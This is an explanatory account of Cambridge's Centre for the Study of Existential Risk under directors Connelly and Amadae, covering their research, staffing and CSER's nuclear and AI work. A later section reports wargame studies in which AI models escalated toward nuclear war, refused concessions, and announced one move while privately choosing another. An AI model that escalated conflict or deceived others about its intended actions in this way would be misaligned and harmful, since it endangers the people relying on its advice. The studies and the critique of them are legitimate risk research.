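Connelly had used AI in his research for about a decade, mainly as a tool for historians and archivists. On 20 October 2023, he and three other historians briefed congressional staff in Washington. He spoke about how AI could help to declassify government documents, according to the American Historical Association (2024), which organised the briefing. The association's handout for the event, *Historical Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, describes how officials could accept some risk and use AI to sort the records instead of checking every page, which would make it easier to protect the small amount of information "that really could kill people".

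The same handout describes existential threats from AI as "unfounded science fiction", which is surprising because it lists the director of CSER as a participant. The handout was joint and the remark is unattributed, so it should not be treated as Connelly's opinion. It appears in a passage about how AI ignores context, which was the theme of another speaker, Jeffrey Yost.

A month later, Connelly himself spoke about the dangers in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, a set of profiles for the launch of ITH. He said that the early history of nuclear weapons had lessons for AI but that much of it was still classified. "Secrecy itself is a risk," he said. A recent conversation with a senior figure at OpenAI had suggested to him that leading people in the industry shared his concerns. He was also considering a project using machine learning to test the "mosaic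 theory", the idea that someone could work out a secret from millions of pieces of harmless information.

Nuclear war worried him most visibly. He thought it was closer than at any time since the end of the Cold War, and that even a limited exchange between India and Pakistan could put enough soot into the air to cause a global famine. He planned to organise his book around the four horsemen of the apocalypse:

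| Horseman | Connelly's subject |
|---|---|
| War | Nuclear war |
| Pestilence | Pandemics |
| Famine | Climate change |
| Death | Apocalyptic movements |

The first three are the threats he had studied in the Hertog programme. The fourth covers people who want the world to end because they expect the next one to be better. None of the horsemen represents AI, but Connelly soon linked it to the fourth. At the event with Harari, he said that some people seemed to welcome AI taking over. He compared them to past millenarian movements, whose members also looked forward to an apocalypse that would reveal a better world. He said some of these "accelerationists" think it would be prejudiced to prefer humans to the machines that might replace them.

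This comparison helps explain why someone might work towards a dangerous outcome, but it is less useful for judging how likely that outcome is, which depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. Connelly seems to have wanted more detail on this himself. He told the audience that he had searched Harari's books for a description of what an AI insurrection would be like and hadn't found one.

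Since returning to Columbia, he has spoken mostly about AI in education and research. In *Chatbots Have Entered the Classroom. What Happens Next?* (2026), he told Columbia Magazine that he was amazed both by what AI can do and by its "outrageous errors". He co-leads a study that surveys first-year students about how they use AI in their writing. It includes a randomised trial of teaching methods that might make them less dependent on chatbots. Early results suggest that very few students submit an essay written entirely by AI, and that many are choosing to use AI less over time.

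Connelly told *Inside Higher Ed* in early 2026 that he doubted AI tools improve learning and worried that students were losing the ability to think for themselves (Evisions, *HEat Index, Issue 95*, 2026). He still uses AI in his own field. In September 2025, History Lab launched an AI assistant that lets anyone ask questions about its archive of declassified documents (History Lab, 2025).

### Connelly's departure

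Columbia University announced on 9 September 2024, well before Connelly left CSER, that he would be its Vice Dean for AI Initiatives for three years (*Arts and Sciences Announces Two New Faculty Leadership Roles in AI*). He was to develop new courses with the engineering school, coordinate discussions of AI across the university and advise on policy. One concern was that AI companies were training their models on academics' work.

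Connelly was still CSER's director in autumn 2024. CSER's advertisement for his successor, *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), had a deadline of 25 November. It calls him the "current postholder" and gives a starting date of 13 January 2025, or as soon as possible afterwards. S. M. Amadae took over in March 2025. An out-of-date biography from Columbia's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies still calls Connelly CSER's director, although it lists an article of his from April 2025.

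The exact day Connelly left is uncertain. If he left when CSER planned to replace him, he served about 18 months of a post funded for five years. He cannot have served much more than 20 months. CSER said he was leaving for an opportunity at Columbia and would remain on its advisory board.

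## S. M. Amadae, from 2025

CSER advertised for Connelly's successor on 29 October 2024, on much less secure terms than his. FLI's grant had helped to fund his post for five years, but the new post was initially for one year, from January 2025. The new director could work full-time, part-time or on secondment. CSER called the position "interim" and said it would use the time to make the case for a permanent post, which would depend on the success of its new master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience.

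The new director would therefore have to help make the job last. The duties included raising money, supporting the teaching and leading CSER's efforts "to secure longevity for the Centre within the University". Applicants needed a PhD in a relevant subject, an international reputation for research and a record of fundraising, but did not need to specialise in AI. The version of the advertisement on a recruitment website listed AI as one of CSER's four research areas, the same four it had reported to its board in 2019.

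### Appointment and length of service

S. M. Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, became Director in March 2025. CSER's online staff list already included her among its research affiliates in January 2025, and she had written about nuclear weapons with Shahar Avin of CSER in 2019.

It is unclear who ran CSER in the weeks before she arrived. The January list still shows Connelly as Director and Jessica Bland as Deputy Director, and there is no public record of an acting head. Connelly may have stayed until March. If he left earlier, Bland is the most likely person to have filled in, because the deputy's job already covered day-to-day operations.

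Amadae seems to have kept her post in Helsinki, much as Connelly kept his at Columbia. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's biography, *Sonja Amadae*, describes her as a tenured member of the University of Helsinki. This would fit a secondment, but the biography does not mention one.

A one-year term starting in March 2025 would have ended in March 2026. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* still listed Amadae among its staff in May 2026, and the magazine *Physics Today* called her CSER's director that August. CSER must have extended or renewed her appointment or made it permanent, but there is no public record of which. She probably still holds the post in late 2026, although the latest confirmation is from August.

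### Amadae's critique of game theory

Amadae's research covers nuclear war, collective action on climate change, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Much of it is about why people and governments fail to cooperate even when cooperating would benefit them all. The University of Helsinki lists two books on the theory behind this problem: *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003), about the Cold War origins of rational choice theory, and *Prisoners of Reason* (2016), about game theory and neoliberal political economy.

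Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its most famous example, the prisoner's dilemma, can also describe an arms race in which two rival states must each decide whether to arm. Each state would most like to arm while the other disarms. Its second choice is for both to disarm, its third is for both to arm, and its last is to disarm alone. Each state does better by arming, whatever the other does. So both arm and get their third choice, when they could have had their second by both disarming.

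In *Prisoners of Reason*, Amadae objects to treating the strategic actor of game theory as a model of rational behaviour in general. Classical liberals expected people to respect one another and avoid doing harm, but she argues that the strategic actor has no such commitments and sees life as a struggle for advantage. People who learn to think this way may come to regard trust and solidarity as irrational, though she thinks they can choose to act differently.

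Game theorists can reply that a player's preferences may include fairness or keeping promises, and then the dilemma may disappear. They have also shown that selfish players can do well by cooperating if they expect to meet again. These are good defences of the mathematics, but less convincing defences of strategists and economists who used the theory while assuming that everyone was selfish.

Amadae has also worked on practical ways to encourage cooperation. In 2021 she became one of the leaders of a €2.75 million European research project, based at Aalto University in Finland, on goods that become more valuable as more people share them. She ran the part on food, and her team developed a community cryptocurrency to record the wider benefits of sustainable purchases. She had directed an international master's programme at Helsinki since 2021. CSER needed someone who could win grants and establish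 a degree, so this experience was probably at least as relevant as her research.

She is finishing a book on what she calls "computational tyranny", the way digital media increasingly envelop human communication and social relations. People could lose a good deal of freedom this way even if no AI system escapes its developers' control.

### AI and nuclear weapons

Amadae's main published work on AI risk is *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (2019), a chapter she wrote with Avin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Most researchers had concentrated on AI in nuclear weapons or their launch systems. The chapter examined less protected systems that could affect a nuclear decision indirectly, such as communications satellites, the simulators planners use to test strategies, and the networks that bring news to officials.

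A nuclear deterrent must always allow authorised people to detect an attack and respond to it, and must never allow anyone else to launch a weapon. Machine learning makes both harder to guarantee, because developers cannot inspect what a system has learned as closely as they can inspect rules they wrote themselves. An adversary can also mislead such a system. Another danger is that many satellites and intelligence systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attacker might think it was disrupting ordinary military communications while its target saw an assault on its nuclear deterrent.

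Avin and Amadae also warned that attackers could use machine learning to make cyber attacks and propaganda campaigns cheaper, larger and harder to trace. They stressed that both threats dated from the Cold War and that machine learning only amplified them. They admitted that it is hard to describe every step from a minor system's failure to an unauthorised launch. They gave good reasons for governments to check these systems, but did not estimate how much the risk had grown.

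By 2026 Amadae was making a more direct argument, about the advice that leaders might get from AI in a crisis. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* quotes her version of it, which has three steps:

1. Leaders may have only about 15 minutes to make a nuclear decision.
2. With so little time, they might default to AI systems.
3. Some AI systems tend to favour rapid escalation.

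If all three are true, a false alarm or a limited clash that people might have contained could turn into a nuclear war.

SIPRI (2025) lends some support to the first two steps. It warned that military AI may leave leaders with even less time, including when armed forces use it only outside nuclear systems. It also warned that an AI system's recommendation can bias a leader towards acting when nobody can see how the system reached it. On this account, AI could be dangerous even if a human always made the final decision. But there is little evidence of how a head of government would treat an AI system's advice in a real nuclear crisis.

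Payne (2026) tested the third step more directly in *AI Arms and Influence*, which had three AI models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced an intended action. It then privately chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides chose at the same time, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

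On rare occasions, the models launched an all-out nuclear attack. A taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop them from taking lesser nuclear steps. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever made concessions or withdrew, even when losing badly.

Deadlines changed the results greatly. Against the other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with deadlines. According to Payne, one model, evidently GPT-5.2, seemed passive when time was unlimited but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. The deadlines limited how long a crisis could last, not how long a model had to think, so they are closer to an ultimatum than to a leader's 15 minutes.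 The results therefore support Amadae's concern about time pressure less strongly than they first appear to.

The design of the games may also have encouraged escalation. One side had to win, and one of the two leaders was meant to be tolerant of risk. Sometimes an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told. The models also played national leaders, whereas Amadae was worried about human leaders who rely on AI. A model that plays a ruthless president might still give cautious advice to a real one.

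No people played the same games, so it is also impossible to say whether they would have been more restrained. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne discusses, compared AI models with national security experts in a scenario involving a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their decisions depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. In another study that year, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts.

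Models also differ from one another. Payne and Alloui-Cros had earlier collected nearly 32,000 decisions from AI models playing repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini exploited opponents who cooperated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile opponents and did disastrously. Amadae was therefore right to say "some systems". The experiments support her third step for simulated crises. Her second step, that leaders would defer to such systems, is the least certain part of the argument.

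### The nuclear weapons course

Nuclear weapons have been Amadae's most visible subject as director. She and colleagues at CSER and Helsinki developed a free textbook, *Nuclear Weapons, Planetary Risks, and Human Consequences*, which is the basis of an open online course on Helsinki's website. CSER announced the course on 16 February 2026, and the University of Cambridge publicised it on 5 May.

The course covers alliances, possible cyber attacks on warhead facilities and the public's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. Amadae told the University of Cambridge that the generation of researchers and arms control experts who understood these dangers had largely gone, as the threat was growing again. The United States, Russia and China had spent the past decade upgrading their weapons and command systems. She wants citizens to understand the costs and strategy well enough to demand more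 openness from their governments.

One of Amadae's main examples is Finland, which joined NATO in 2023 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The country used to firmly oppose nuclear weapons, but Amadae says public feeling has shifted, and Alexander Stubb campaigned for the presidency while open to nuclear sharing, in which a country helps host or deliver an ally's weapons. Amadae had followed such changes as a leader of a project that polled Finns about defence.

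She also criticizes Britain, which she says is in the "driver's seat" of nuclear proliferation in Europe because it has brought back B61-12 bombs, a type of weapon it gave up in the 1990s. She says this may violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though NATO governments have long maintained that nuclear sharing is compatible with it. More generally, she complains that British leaders have not properly examined when anyone would use the bombs.

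### Studying several risks together

In the *Physics Today* article *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, Feder (2026) reported Amadae's case for a centre that studies many dangers. A volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter can all cause food shortages, so preparing for shortages gives a government some protection against all three. She thinks looking at several threats together "enables a broader-minded analysis" than studying one at a time.

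The argument works best for disasters that cause similar damage. It applies less to prevention, because a treaty on warheads will not prevent a volcanic eruption, and stored food will not help control an AI system. Daniel Holz, who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, gave Feder a version that applies better to AI. He said that people who worry about AI usually worry about "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command systems, infrastructure, cyber attacks or disinformation. They therefore need to understand the other subject too.

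Amadae gave Feder examples of CSER's practical work. Its researchers have spent time inside government agencies, where they passed on findings about arms control and online regulation. A CSER researcher developed a bond index that lets large investors see where their money goes and avoid fossil fuels or, if they choose, AI. CSER has taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders to show them how easily their decisions can make conflict more likely. Amadae said it was "eye-opening" how easy it was to persuade them to buy more types of weapons.

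### The master's degree and the planned PhD

The MPhil matters to CSER's future because CSER had tied the case for a permanent director to it. The first class started in October 2025, about seven months after Amadae arrived, and graduated in July 2026. It had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds including mathematics, philosophy, medicine and politics. According to Feder, the graduates are going into finance, the civil service and think tanks, among other fields.

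CSER has not published a standard for judging the MPhil's success, but 30 students is a respectable start for a specialised course in a new field. CSER plans a PhD programme that will take its first students in autumn 2027, and Amadae said some of the MPhil graduates are interested in it. Doctorates take several years, so the plan suggests that CSER expects to keep operating for some time. Amadae cannot take all the credit for the MPhil, since CSER was already preparing it when it advertised her job.

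### AI in CSER's work, 2025 and 2026

When Amadae took over, CSER had already lost several of its AI specialists. In January 2025 it listed Ó hÉigeartaigh, John Burden, Jess Whittlestone and Matthijs Maas under "Alumni", although Ó hÉigeartaigh still directed the AI:FAR programme and Maas remained an affiliate. Avin, an experienced researcher on AI risk, was still on the staff, and by May 2026 he had been promoted from Senior Research Associate to Assistant Research Professor.

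The clearest sign of Amadae's priorities is a job CSER (2025) advertised that May for a research assistant to work closely with her. The topics included nuclear war and AI's impact on "human abilities to govern catastrophic risk", which closely match her research. But the post was initially for 12 months at three days a week, so it was a small addition to CSER's AI work.

Anthony Torres-Ruesta, another researcher at CSER, came to AI from infectious diseases. He studied malaria parasites and mosquito-borne viruses for his PhD and later contributed to Singapore's response to COVID-19. At CSER he studies the use of AI to prepare for epidemics, according to Wolfson College, Cambridge's *Dr Anthony Torres-Ruesta*. He is concerned that the benefits will be unequal and that people could misuse the tools. His project is meant to produce practical rules and policies for governments. There is no record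 of how much Amadae had to do with his appointment.

CSER's publications from early 2026 show a similar mixture. A copy of its homepage from 20 March, preserved by Longterm Wiki, features four recent publications:

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| 17 February | AI and higher education |
| 19 February | Climate tipping points after warming passes 1.5°C |
| 6 March | How people move during a volcanic eruption |
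| 13 March | AI and the acquisition of biological weapons |

Half of them are about AI, but four publications from one month cannot show a trend.

The study of higher education used a horizon scan, a structured search for issues that have not yet received much attention. For *A Horizon Scan of AI and Higher Education*, Beard, Roehrick and colleagues asked 27 experts in Britain and the United States to suggest issues and score them anonymously. The experts then discussed the suggestions and scored them again, cutting the list from 72 issues to 14. Most of the final issues were about teaching and the future of universities, such as students failing to learn basic skills or relying on AI companions. One was the need for students to learn how to help society reduce existential risks, including those from AI and nuclear war.

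Everyone who took part in the scan agreed that AI was already transforming higher education, but SJ Beard of CSER and colleagues acknowledged that people who doubted this were less likely to join. The scan also provides little evidence of Amadae's influence, because Beard ran it with Connelly, who was by then back at Columbia.

CSER's 2026 conference on catastrophic risk, which concentrated on problems of governance, also covered AI. *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*, a call for posters from the Cambridge research centre C2D3, mentions sessions on technology and AI, climate breakdown and threats to health.

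Most of this work combines AI with another subject, and none of it is mainly about people losing control of AI itself. A terrorist who uses AI to obtain a biological weapon, or a president who follows bad advice from AI, could cause a catastrophe even if the system did exactly what its developers intended. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues its own ends and people cannot stop it. Jo Jiao, a student who helped start an AI safety group at Holz's laboratory, described this to Feder as "a smart system conspiring against humans". Amadae's interest in whether people can still govern risks is related, but AI could weaken governments and public debate without conspiring against anyone.

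CSER's affiliates in January 2025 included David Krueger and Fazl Barez, AI safety researchers who study loss of control more directly. But affiliates generally have their main jobs elsewhere, and CSER's director does not set their research agendas.
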